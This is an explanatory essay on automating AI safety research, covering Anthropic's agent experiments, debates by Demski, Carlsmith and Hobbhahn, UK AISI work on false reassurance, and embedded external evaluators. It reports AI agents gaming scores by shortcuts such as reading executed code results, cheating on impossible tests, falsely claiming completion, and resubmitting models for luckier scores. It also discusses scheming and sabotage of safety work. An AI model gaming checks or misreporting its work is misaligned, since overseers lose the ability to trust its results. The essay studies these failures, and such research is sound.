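The Anthropic Fellows programme gives people from outside the company funding and a mentor for several months of safety research. Fellows study open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. This keeps them from studying the company's unreleased models, but makes their results easier for others to check and build on.

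One Fellows project, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), shows what a company can add. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better methods of weak-to-strong supervision. For comparison, two researchers first spent seven days improving on methods from earlier work. Both the researchers and the agents experimented on two small Qwen models, with about 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. The agents' work cost about $18,000, and their best method did far better than the researchers' on these models.

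Anthropic then tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its products, and found no statistically significant improvement. It cautions that it tried only one idea, with a simple way of scoring it. This test was the only step that required a private model and a company's training systems, so an outside group that had made the same discovery would have had to stop at the earlier, encouraging result.

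In August 2026 Anthropic said that it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Engineers in these jobs may protect models from theft, keep services running or safeguard customers' data, all of which can make a company safer. But this isn't pairing in Demski's sense, because they aren't building research tools and no safety researcher is testing the results on a problem of their own. The move does show how quickly a large company can redirect engineers, though it could move them back just as quickly. Even a small fraction of those 150 people would have been a much larger engineering team than Coordinal's two founders.

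Google DeepMind has a separate team for long-term safety research but has kept it close to its products. In early 2025 it was advertising for both research scientists and research engineers to join this team, called AGI Safety and Alignment, and it had another team for the safety of its Gemini models. So researchers and engineers worked on long-term safety in the same team, and the Gemini safety team could apply their findings to a product. The job advertisement doesn't show how often findings were applied this way, or whether the engineers mostly built tools or ran experiments.

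### Inside or outside?

Commenters on Hobbhahn's post argued about whether an organisation outside the AI companies should try to automate safety research. The main supporter wrote that they had been promoting the idea with Ronak Mehta and Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, and were raising money for an organisation to do the work. This was very probably Jacques Thibodeau, because he was starting Coordinal with Mehta at the time. The person who questioned him is harder to identify.

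The questioner asked whether the same ideas would go further at a major AI company. Outside organisations already did good work on evaluating models and on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. But the questioner thought automating research depended much more on frontier models, computing power and tools, so people who wanted to do it might be better off joining a company's safety team first.

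The supporter replied that companies probably wouldn't work as closely with independent researchers, or automate other people's research programmes. He thought outsiders got access to new models early enough, but lacked the software and infrastructure to use them well, which might take more than two years to build. With good enough software, outsiders might get as much from current models as others would from the next generation. Grant-makers, governments and corporate donors could together provide several million dollars' worth of computing.

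Later events give each of them some support. The Fellows project shows that useful experiments don't always require an unreleased model or a huge budget. Claude Opus 4.6 was publicly available, and Anthropic has published the code and data. Anthropic's later work on ten alignment failures used public benchmarks. But outsiders couldn't have run the test on Anthropic's production systems, and they can't count on full use of the best models, as Kirgis and colleagues found with Anthropic's strongest model.

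The supporter was too optimistic about money, at least in his own case. Hobbhahn had suggested that a funder give a new organisation about $2.5 million to automate one specific piece of safety work. Staff would cost $1 million and experiments $1.1 million. The remaining $400,000 would pay for a series of runs, each using twice as much computing power as the last, and the funder would pay for larger runs only if the results kept improving predictably. Coordinal's first public donations and its investment came to $135,000, about 5 per cent of the $2.5 million, although it also had some nonprofit funding. It closed before anyone could find out whether better software would have made up for weaker models. Companies also release better coding agents every few months, so two years is a long time to spend on infrastructure.

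His prediction about outside research programmes has held up better. Another commenter on the post named seven theorists whose work they wanted boosted, including Wentworth and Demski. None of the company projects described above was built around any of these theorists' programmes. The companies do help them indirectly, because a theorist can pay for Claude Code, but a company won't adjust a general product to one person's corrections. A company might also be helping a few outside researchers without announcing it.

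The Fellows project suggests a way to use both settings. An outside pair could develop a method on small open-weights models, then ask a company to try it on a large private one. The company would need to lend a few engineers for a short time, and could report the result without sharing the model. But if the method failed, someone inside the company would have to be free to tell the pair why.

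## What goes wrong if automating safety research is the whole safety approach?

The companies that can best afford to pair researchers with engineers also want AI to do the research. OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build an automated alignment researcher, and Anthropic's agents already look for better training methods. Demski thinks automating research is a poor choice for anyone's whole safety plan. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, he describes people whose main approach to alignment is using AI to accelerate alignment work. He says they are "solving for X" in "use AI to accelerate X". Because this is circular, he wants the researcher in a pair to bring their own approach to safety.

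### The circularity problem

Demski makes the objection in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. A plan to use AI to accelerate X can make AI safe only if X is research that would make AI safe.
2. Whoever carries out the plan therefore needs some idea of what that research is, and some way to tell good examples from bad ones.
3. If the plan is their only approach to safety, then X is the plan itself.
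4. Putting the plan in place of X gives "use AI to accelerate using AI to accelerate X", and repeating the substitution never produces any research. So nobody has said what the AI should work on, or how to recognise success.

A tool that makes research ten times faster turns five projects a year into fifty, but it turns none into none.

The argument works well against an organisation that employs only people who build research agents and expects the agents to choose the questions. If the agents write a thousand papers, nobody there can tell which papers would make the next model safer. The organisation could hire someone who can, but that person would bring the independent view that Demski asks for.

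The argument is weaker against most real teams, because step 3 is rarely true of them. A team can automate one well-defined piece of work and still have other ideas about safety. Even the Superalignment team had something to put in place of X, since weak-to-strong supervision is a safety problem in its own right. Demski says that such a plan makes it easy to miss "a certain sort of grounding", but he doesn't accuse that team of wanting to remove people altogether, and he gives no example of a team that has missed this grounding. His claim is still plausible, because a team that spends most of its week improving agents has less time for its other ideas about safety and may hire people who never had any such ideas.

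People could escape the circle by doing some safety research themselves and using it to build an agent they can trust with simple experiments. They might then use the results to work out how to check a slightly more capable agent, and so on. Each later round depends on the one before, but the first depends on research that people did without the agents. The main case for automation relies on a plan of this kind.

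### The case for automating anyway

The fullest version is Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, published in April 2025. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies that would automate this research.

His main reason is that safety research may not finish before somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, if the research still depends on people, who are slow and few. AI can speed up the building of more powerful AI, which can then speed up the work further. Suppose the remaining safety research would take people ten years, and superintelligence is two years away. If agents can do 80 per cent of the research almost instantly and people must do the rest, it takes two years and finishes just in time. If agents can do only 70 per cent, it takes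 three years and finishes a year late. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much of the research agents can do and on whether anyone can slow down AI development. Carlsmith considers slowing down extremely important, but he doubts that a long global pause is achievable.

He proposes aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), an AI that safely does every thinking task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, which would itself count as an alignment MVP. So if people can solve the whole alignment problem alone, they can also build the MVP and then finish the work with its help. They may be able to build it even if they can't solve the whole problem alone. People can keep supervising it, so the proposal doesn't require them to hand over control.

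Critics sometimes mock automating safety research as getting AI to do "our alignment homework". Carlsmith replies that nobody says the same about cancer research or programming, where people are glad to have the help. This is a fair reply to the word "homework", but it doesn't answer the objection that nobody could check the AI's research.

Most of the essay is about evaluating research, which Carlsmith sorts into three kinds by how people judge it. The first kind has a number that should go up, such as a score on an honesty test. The second, normal science, has no single number, but researchers can run further experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics, and people have a good record of judging such work. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people can only think and argue, and often keep disagreeing. Safety research includes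 all three. Experiments on how models behave are mostly normal science, while much of Demski's and Wentworth's work is closer to conceptual research, apart from the parts they can prove.

Carlsmith recommends starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and doing an enormous amount of it. Some of those experiments would test ways of judging research that can't be checked so directly. For example, agents could try many versions of scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they can't easily judge alone. Other agents could study what goes on inside a model, or how its behaviour on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks they can't. By the time agents were producing conceptual research, people would have better reasons to trust or distrust it.

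He accepts a limit that resembles Demski's. If building the alignment MVP required a lot of conceptual help from AI, then "on pain of circularity" that help would have to come from something other than the MVP. He is cautiously optimistic that building it doesn't require such help, and that most of the remaining work is experiments like today's. If he is wrong, the first round of the plan will fail because it lacks research that only people like Wentworth are trying to do.

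A commenter on a related post by Marius Hobbhahn saw a danger even if Carlsmith is right about that. Someone who automates the experiments but not the theory might set off rapid self-improvement in AI without any framework that still holds for a superintelligence. The same agents would presumably help with experiments that make AI stronger as well as those that make it safer.

Carlsmith also considers alternatives to automation, but thinks it unwise to count on the problem being easy, progress being slow anyway, governments agreeing to a long pause, or AI helping scientists to copy human brains into software. He says automation could also fail, for example through shortages of data, money, effort or time. So his essay supports making automation a large part of safety work, but his plan still needs people who know what they are looking for.

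### Known procedures and new ideas

Hobbhahn wants to start now for similar reasons. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, he says that companies will automate capabilities research regardless, that safety already gets less attention, and that people will struggle to make superhuman AI safe without AI's help. But for now he expects more from automating procedures that people designed than from automating research itself.

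Research into what happens inside models has examples of both. Once researchers have decided what a "feature" of a neural network is, labelling thousands of features is repetitive work that a model can do. Trying small variations on a known method is slightly harder, but still mostly involves running experiments. Inventing a new approach is hardest, partly because researchers haven't worked out how to tell whether it is better. Hobbhahn thinks they have struggled with this for about five years. Agents that produced new approaches faster would face the same problem sooner.

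Hobbhahn calls it a bad plan to build a very capable AI and then just ask it to "solve alignment". The company would have no good reason to trust that AI with the job. The request is also too vague, and a more specific one would be more likely to succeed. And the AI's plan might be so complicated that people couldn't judge it unless they had already thought hard about what a good plan looks like. The last two points are very close to Demski's, although Hobbhahn is trying to speed automation up.

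His remedy is for researchers to prepare by writing many well-defined project proposals for future agents and designing measures that can identify real progress among thousands of results. The measures have to withstand agents that try to exploit them. In a pair, the researcher can write the proposals and the engineer can turn the measures into software. One commenter's more detailed suggestions included giving each measure a version number, so that nobody compares scores from different versions, and paying people who find a way to raise a score without improving safety.

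Hobbhahn sketched how research automation might progress, from agents that can do a well-defined 30-minute project but have mostly useless ideas, to agents that can do months of work and have ideas as good as a top researcher's. In between, an agent that can do projects of more than eight hours, even loosely defined ones, would have fairly useful ideas. How long an agent runs is a poor guide to its place on this scale. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked for six days, and the experts rejected both papers.

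### False reassurance without sabotage

Much of the worry about automated safety research concerns scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims and might sabotage the work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this approach could fail catastrophically even if no agent schemes. The four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

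A company might use one generation of agents to work out whether the next is safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. If the company believes a wrong assessment, it may release a dangerous system and then use that system to produce the next assessment.

The assessment is difficult because it depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear test of success. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because it is hard to say exactly what makes the answer right, but people do it reliably. A task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of the answer is systematically wrong. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a large one. Many physicists were similarly wrong about the ether, a substance they thought light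 travelled through, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because the first clear evidence of it could be a disaster.

People make these mistakes too, so the argument needs some reason to think that agents would make things worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones people miss.
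- Agents make mistakes that no person would, and reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
- Copies of one model share the same blind spots.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between results become harder to trace.
- The correct solution might depend on reasoning that no person can follow.

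The paper supports the first point with recent figures. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The prediction that they will get harder to catch is reasonable, but the paper argues for it without an experiment comparing agents' hidden errors with people's.

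Shared blind spots do damage even when every paper is sound on its own terms. The paper gives the example of ten studies that all suggest the next agent isn't scheming but depend on the same theory of how agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before the studies, scheming seems as likely as not. If the theory is right, each study gives a reassuring result 80 per cent of the time when the agent is honest and 40 per cent of the time when it is scheming. If all ten results are reassuring, someone who treats them as independent doubles the odds of honesty ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and puts the risk of scheming at about 0.1 per cent.

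Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, the studies look reassuring 80 per cent of the time whether or not the agent is scheming. The risk is then about 9 per cent, roughly ninety times higher. Another ninety reassuring studies based on the same theory would barely lower the risk. A single study based on a different theory could lower it much more, which is one practical reason to want researchers who disagree with the prevailing approach.

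Carlsmith agrees that somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk, and that this is partly conceptual work. He hopes people can do it without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues think even a well-run programme with people in charge could go wrong at this step, because people are bad at spotting how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also doubt that scalable oversight will make the plan work soon. Existing methods break a hard question into easier ones, but some of the easier questions still need judgement that experts disagree about, and no method yet combines connected answers well.

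Wentworth has described a simpler route to the same end, which Demski took up in early 2025. It depends on slop, AI output that looks sound at first but fails on close inspection. A company asks its AI how to keep a superintelligence safe and gets slop. The staff can't find the fault, so they implement the false solution and let the AI improve itself faster. By the time anyone realises the problem isn't solved, it is too late to stop.

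In Wentworth's story, one bad answer is enough to cause disaster, but the company also has to stake everything on that answer when nobody there can check it and no smaller failure has warned them first. That would be reckless, but it is easier to imagine at a company that has no other plan for making AI safe and has a competitor close behind.

The experts who reviewed the papers for Kirgis and colleagues found the faults, which is some evidence that people can still recognise slop. But they had spent months on the same questions, and no such reviewer exists for a problem that no one has worked on. The circularity problem is therefore partly a staffing problem, because an organisation that stops doing its own safety research may, after a few years, employ nobody who could tell that the agents' answer is wrong.

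### The April experiment

Anthropic has published two experiments on how well agents can do safety research when the measure of success is clear. The first is the April 2026 Fellows project on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one.

Anthropic scored each teaching method by the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

(strong model after the weak model's lessons − weak model) / (strong model at its best − weak model)

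A score of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it could. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong model could reach 80. The best method from Anthropic's two researchers scored 0.23, which would take the strong model to 64.6 per cent. The agents' best method scored 0.97, which would take it to 79.4.

The comparison slightly favours the agents because the nine of them worked 800 hours in total, while the two researchers worked roughly 110 hours over their seven days, assuming eight hours a day each. But an agent cost only about $22 an hour, including computing, so a company can easily afford the extra hours.

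The 97 per cent figure so far applies only to two small models, and the agents' success carried over only in part. Their best method, developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. Their second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made programming worse. The best method brought no significant improvement in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, though that trial was too limited to show that the agents' ideas never work on large models. Anthropic says that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

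Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One told the strong model to ignore its teacher and choose the most common answer to a mathematics question, because that answer was usually right. Another ran the code that the strong model was meant to judge and read off the result. Anthropic caught these tricks and disqualified them, but it had to know the purpose of the experiment to recognise them, because they looked like good methods from the score alone.

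Anthropic also shaped the search by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the two researchers. Giving the agents a fixed sequence of steps made them perform worse. This suggests that a researcher can help agents by pointing them in different directions and then letting them work on their own.

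### The August experiment

The second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is broader. Agents worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and giving in to attempts to get harmful answers. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain the model, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and shared their results.

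Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the software calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If a method closes 50, 40 and 0 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 30 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore couldn't score well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

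The best methods reduced all ten faults. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained models on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the improvement held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, a test in which one AI invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour in another, the trained models did better on almost every fault. These checks are more demanding than those in April, so the results are more convincing.

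The comparison between agents and human researchers is the most relevant to pairing, but it needs careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had 2.5 years of experience on average and had each published on at least one of the faults. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea scored above zero without failing a check on the model's general abilities.

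But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise the idea. The agents tested roughly 150 methods for each fault, and the comparison used the best of them. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the top score would typically be about 8 points above the method's true score. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, and that researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

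The total costs were closer than the hourly rates. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips, and delivered a method with results. A researcher earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours spent producing one untested idea.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding in April that starting points help, but the August agents could draw on a literature survey from the start, and the April starting points were useful because they differed from one another. Chen and colleagues also tried giving five agents five different human ideas, and that didn't help either. So on problems like these, a researcher's suggestion for the next experiment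 may no longer help much.

An appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the winning methods also made all ten models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the faults. The check meant to protect the models' general abilities passed these methods because its samples were too small to reliably detect drops below about 11 to 13 points. The later version says the methods "largely" preserve general ability, and its title no longer includes "reliably".

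In a final test, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Carlsmith hopes for this arrangement, in which one model helps to align its successor, while Bowkis and colleagues worry about it. The first result is encouraging, but the agent had been improving its score on the same kind of test used to evaluate it, and the test covered only the ten faults.

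Claude models also did most of the checking. One read the agents' code for cheating, and others invented the situations in Petri and judged the answers. A blind spot they share could affect both the methods and the checks, as in the example of the ten reassuring studies. The reviewers, also Claude models, did confirm cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

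### Who chose the problem

In both experiments, people decided what the agents should work on and what would count as success.

| Part of the work | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Anthropic's researchers | Chen and colleagues |
| Choosing the measure | Anthropic's researchers, who used one from earlier human research | Chen and colleagues, who selected public benchmarks and inspected them by hand |
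| Proposing methods | Agents, from vague starting points that people wrote | Agents, mostly building on published methods |
| Running experiments | Agents | Agents |
| Setting the rules against cheating | People | People, with AI models to enforce them |

Choosing the measure took work. Before accepting each benchmark in August, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 of the model's responses. They left out benchmarks that a model already nearly passed and those on which it scored so low that it might lack the ability. They also found that agents working on only one benchmark produced methods that didn't carry over to new tests. If the researchers had used only one, the agents would have reported such a method as a success.

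The April measure dates from 2023, when OpenAI researchers, including Sutskever and Leike, introduced it in a paper on weak-to-strong supervision. Jan Hendrik Kirchner was an author of both that paper and the August study. Wentworth considers operationalisation the real bottleneck, and here it meant thinking of using a weak model as a stand-in for human supervisors, then finding a way to quantify it. People had done this three years before the agents started.

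The agents also depended on human research for their methods. For flattery, 98 per cent of their proposals built on one published approach. In the only run where Chen and colleagues took away the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the distance on flattery, down from 29.4 per cent. In Demski's equation, X was the existing literature, which the agents accelerated very effectively.

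Anthropic does not claim that its agents are general-purpose safety researchers. It says it chose an unusually suitable problem for its April work, and Chen and colleagues describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. This fits Demski's proposal, because the people involved have a view of what would make AI safe. The approach would become circular if the company let agents choose the measures too. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen as automation advances, and point out that a hidden flaw in such a measure would then spread to all the research that relied on it.

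Agents could also leave the most important faults untouched. Chen and colleagues note that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or rare, or because they were too faint in weaker models to seem worth measuring. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. Safety research could then fall behind capabilities research even if agents did both. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which faults the next generation will have, and building software that turns a few examples of a new fault into a test. The software would still need those examples, and someone would have to recognise the first one as a fault.

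## How can tool-building and safety work be kept apart?

In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski wants "some distance" as a remedy for the circularity problem, but the phrase could mean several things. Physical distance is neither necessary nor enough for two people to judge a tool independently. A pair has to settle whose research goal comes first, who employs and pays each person, who sees what, and who decides whether the tool works or should be dropped. It can choose close contact on some of these questions and separation on others.

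### Four things to settle

If the researcher's goal comes first, the engineer has to build for the researcher's actual problem, even when a model handles it badly. This keeps the research from drifting towards whatever the tool does well, but the engineer may go without useful feedback for long periods. For example, a theorist who spends the spring choosing between two definitions of trust might produce no proofs to test until the summer.

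A researcher whose salary comes out of the tool's budget has a reason to find the tool promising, and an engineer whose contract ends with the project has a reason to keep it going. Separate funding lets either of them call the tool a failure without losing their job. But with two employers, there are two sets of confidentiality rules, and no shared manager can free up the researcher's time when the engineer needs it.

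Restricting what each person sees reduces feedback the most. The engineer learns from the researcher's unfinished arguments, and the researcher can often explain a bad answer only after reading the prompt that produced it. So the pair should share nearly everything, with two exceptions. The researcher can try a problem before looking at the tool's answer, which delays feedback by a few hours or days. Whoever judges the finished work shouldn't know which parts the tool helped with.

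Neither member of the pair is well placed to decide whether the project should continue, because the engineer has put months into the tool and the researcher may have grown used to it. An outsider has no such attachment, but needs time to understand the research and may cancel a tool that is slow to become useful. The pair can make the daily decisions, such as which fault to fix next, and leave only the decision to continue or stop to the outsider.

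### Independent verification

Engineers who build software for spacecraft and other dangerous systems have a long-established answer to a similar problem, called independent verification and validation. Verification checks that each stage of the work meets its requirements, and validation checks that the finished system does what its users need. IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines three kinds of independence for the people who do this:

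- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own analysis tools where they can, and test any tools they have to share.
- Managerial independence means that they answer to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and can report what they find without pressure from the developers.
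- Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget, so they can't stop an awkward inquiry by cutting off its money.

NASA set up its own programme in 1993, after the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and a National Research Council review called for more independent checking. The programme answers to NASA's safety and mission assurance office rather than to the missions whose software it examines. Its analysts check whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond when something goes wrong.

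IEEE 1012 also allows weaker forms of independence. In integrated verification, the checkers work beside the developers and comment on unfinished work, so the developers learn of faults quickly. The two groups keep separate management and funding, but the checkers lose some technical independence because they absorb the developers' view of the problem. This arrangement is probably the closest match to a good pairing of safety researcher and engineer.

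A paired researcher is only partly like a verifier, because the researcher helps to shape the product as well as checking it. NASA's analysts can compare flight software with written requirements, but nobody can write down in advance what a good answer about trust between agents looks like, so the researcher supplies the requirements one correction at a time. After six months the tool reflects the researcher's judgement, so by the standard's definition the researcher is no longer technically independent of it. Somebody else therefore needs to verify the tool, though the researcher is still the right person to guide it.

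### Why a shared blind spot matters

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the errors in a set of proofs. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If they miss the same errors because they share a blind spot, the three together still miss 20 per cent.

Most groups are somewhere in between. The table shows how many of 1,000 errors get past every reviewer when each still misses 200, but they all miss some of the same ones.

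| Errors that every reviewer is bound to miss | Missed by all three reviewers | Missed by all of ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 26 | 20 |
| 100 | 101 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |

Even if only a tenth of the errors each reviewer misses are missed by all of them, three reviewers let through more than three times as many errors as they would if their misses were independent. Adding seven more reviewers barely helps, because all ten miss the same 20 errors.

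A researcher can acquire a blind spot from a tool. The rule against circular proofs in the earlier example missed a proof whose conclusion was hidden in a definition. A theorist who works with that rule every day may come to look for circularity only in the numbered steps, where the flags appear, and stop questioning the definitions. The theorist and the tool then miss the same circular proofs, and a second theorist who has used the tool for a year adds little. A colleague who has never used it could be more valuable, even if they miss more errors overall.

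### The "competence shadow"

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) formally models this effect for safety engineers, who list the ways in which a robot, car or medical device could hurt someone. The "shadow" is the set of dangers an engineer fails to consider because an AI's list came first. Siddique describes four causes. The engineer thinks in the categories the AI's list uses. Checking its items takes time that could go into looking for missing ones. Engineers doubt a danger they have noticed if the AI didn't mention it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule.

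The paper compares four ways of working. In its main example, an unaided engineer finds 85 per cent of the safety issues and the AI finds 65 per cent.

| Way of working | What happens | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI drafts the analysis and one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three engineers and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines their lists | 88% |
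| Tool augmentation | Engineers do all the safety reasoning and the AI does the formatting and paperwork | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | An engineer finishes an analysis, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

Siddique calculates the result for serial dependency by multiplying the causes together. The calculation assumes that the AI's categories leave 80 per cent of the possible problems within the engineer's reach, that the engineer spends 30 per cent of the effort looking for new ones, and that the engineer keeps 70 per cent of the new findings despite self-doubt. The product, *α*, is 0.168. Cutting the schedule from 40 hours to 24 leaves a share, *γ*, of 0.6 of the original time. The engineer would have found 85 per cent of issues alone, but now finds only 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 8.6 per cent, of those the AI missed. That adds 3 percentage points to the AI's 65 per cent.

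Reviewing an AI's draft does no harm only if the AI is good enough to make up for this loss. If *h* is the share of issues that the unaided engineer finds, the AI's own share must be at least

*h*(1 − *αγ*) / (1 − *αγh*)

With the values above, the paper's formula gives about 84 per cent, not the 74 per cent printed in the paper. On the corrected figure, the AI has to be almost as good as the engineer before the engineer can safely start from its draft.

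The table doesn't compare the four ways of working on equal terms, because independent analysis has three engineers and serial dependency has one. With three engineers, serial dependency would find about 73 per cent of the issues. The formula for independent analysis is also flawed. It gives 84 per cent for a single engineer, which is less than that engineer finds alone, even though adding the AI's list to the engineer's can't reduce the number of issues found.

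The 90 per cent figure for human-initiated exploration also leaves out any loss of time, although Siddique says that a shorter schedule would affect the engineer's first analysis. If the engineer loses 40 per cent of the time here too, the figure falls to about 67 per cent, no better than reviewing a draft. Letting the researcher think first therefore helps little if the tool becomes a reason to allow less time for thinking.

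Siddique chose these percentages as plausible values, not measurements, and calls for controlled studies to replace them. The paper models safety engineering and reports no trial with AI safety researchers. It does cite some evidence that how people use AI can matter a great deal. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Theorists choosing definitions may fairly often face such tasks.

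### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to give outsiders close access while trying to keep those outsiders' judgement independent. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This isn't pairing, because the evaluators don't build research tools, but they too have to work beside people whose work they judge.

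Publication quickly became the main dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

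Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can object in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

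Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money or operations. On paper, the evaluator's money and judgement are separate from the company's while most information flows freely, much as in integrated verification. Managerial independence is weaker, because Anthropic chose the evaluator and set the limits on access. A month before the announcement, SE Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would have no authority Anthropic couldn't take back. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

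METR has still reached conclusions that Anthropic might not have wanted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have little means of checking the reasoning. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the redactions kept competitors from learning how to go faster, and that this work was separate from the embedded programme. It is therefore evidence about METR's willingness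 to disagree, but not yet about how the new arrangement performs.

OpenAI's version gives outsiders less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. Its staff get six weeks from early December, with access to at least one internal model and records of the models' reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI approves the individual staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

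Critics objected most to the limits on assessors' conversations with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help an assessor find blind spots. She complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied in the NPR article that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise.

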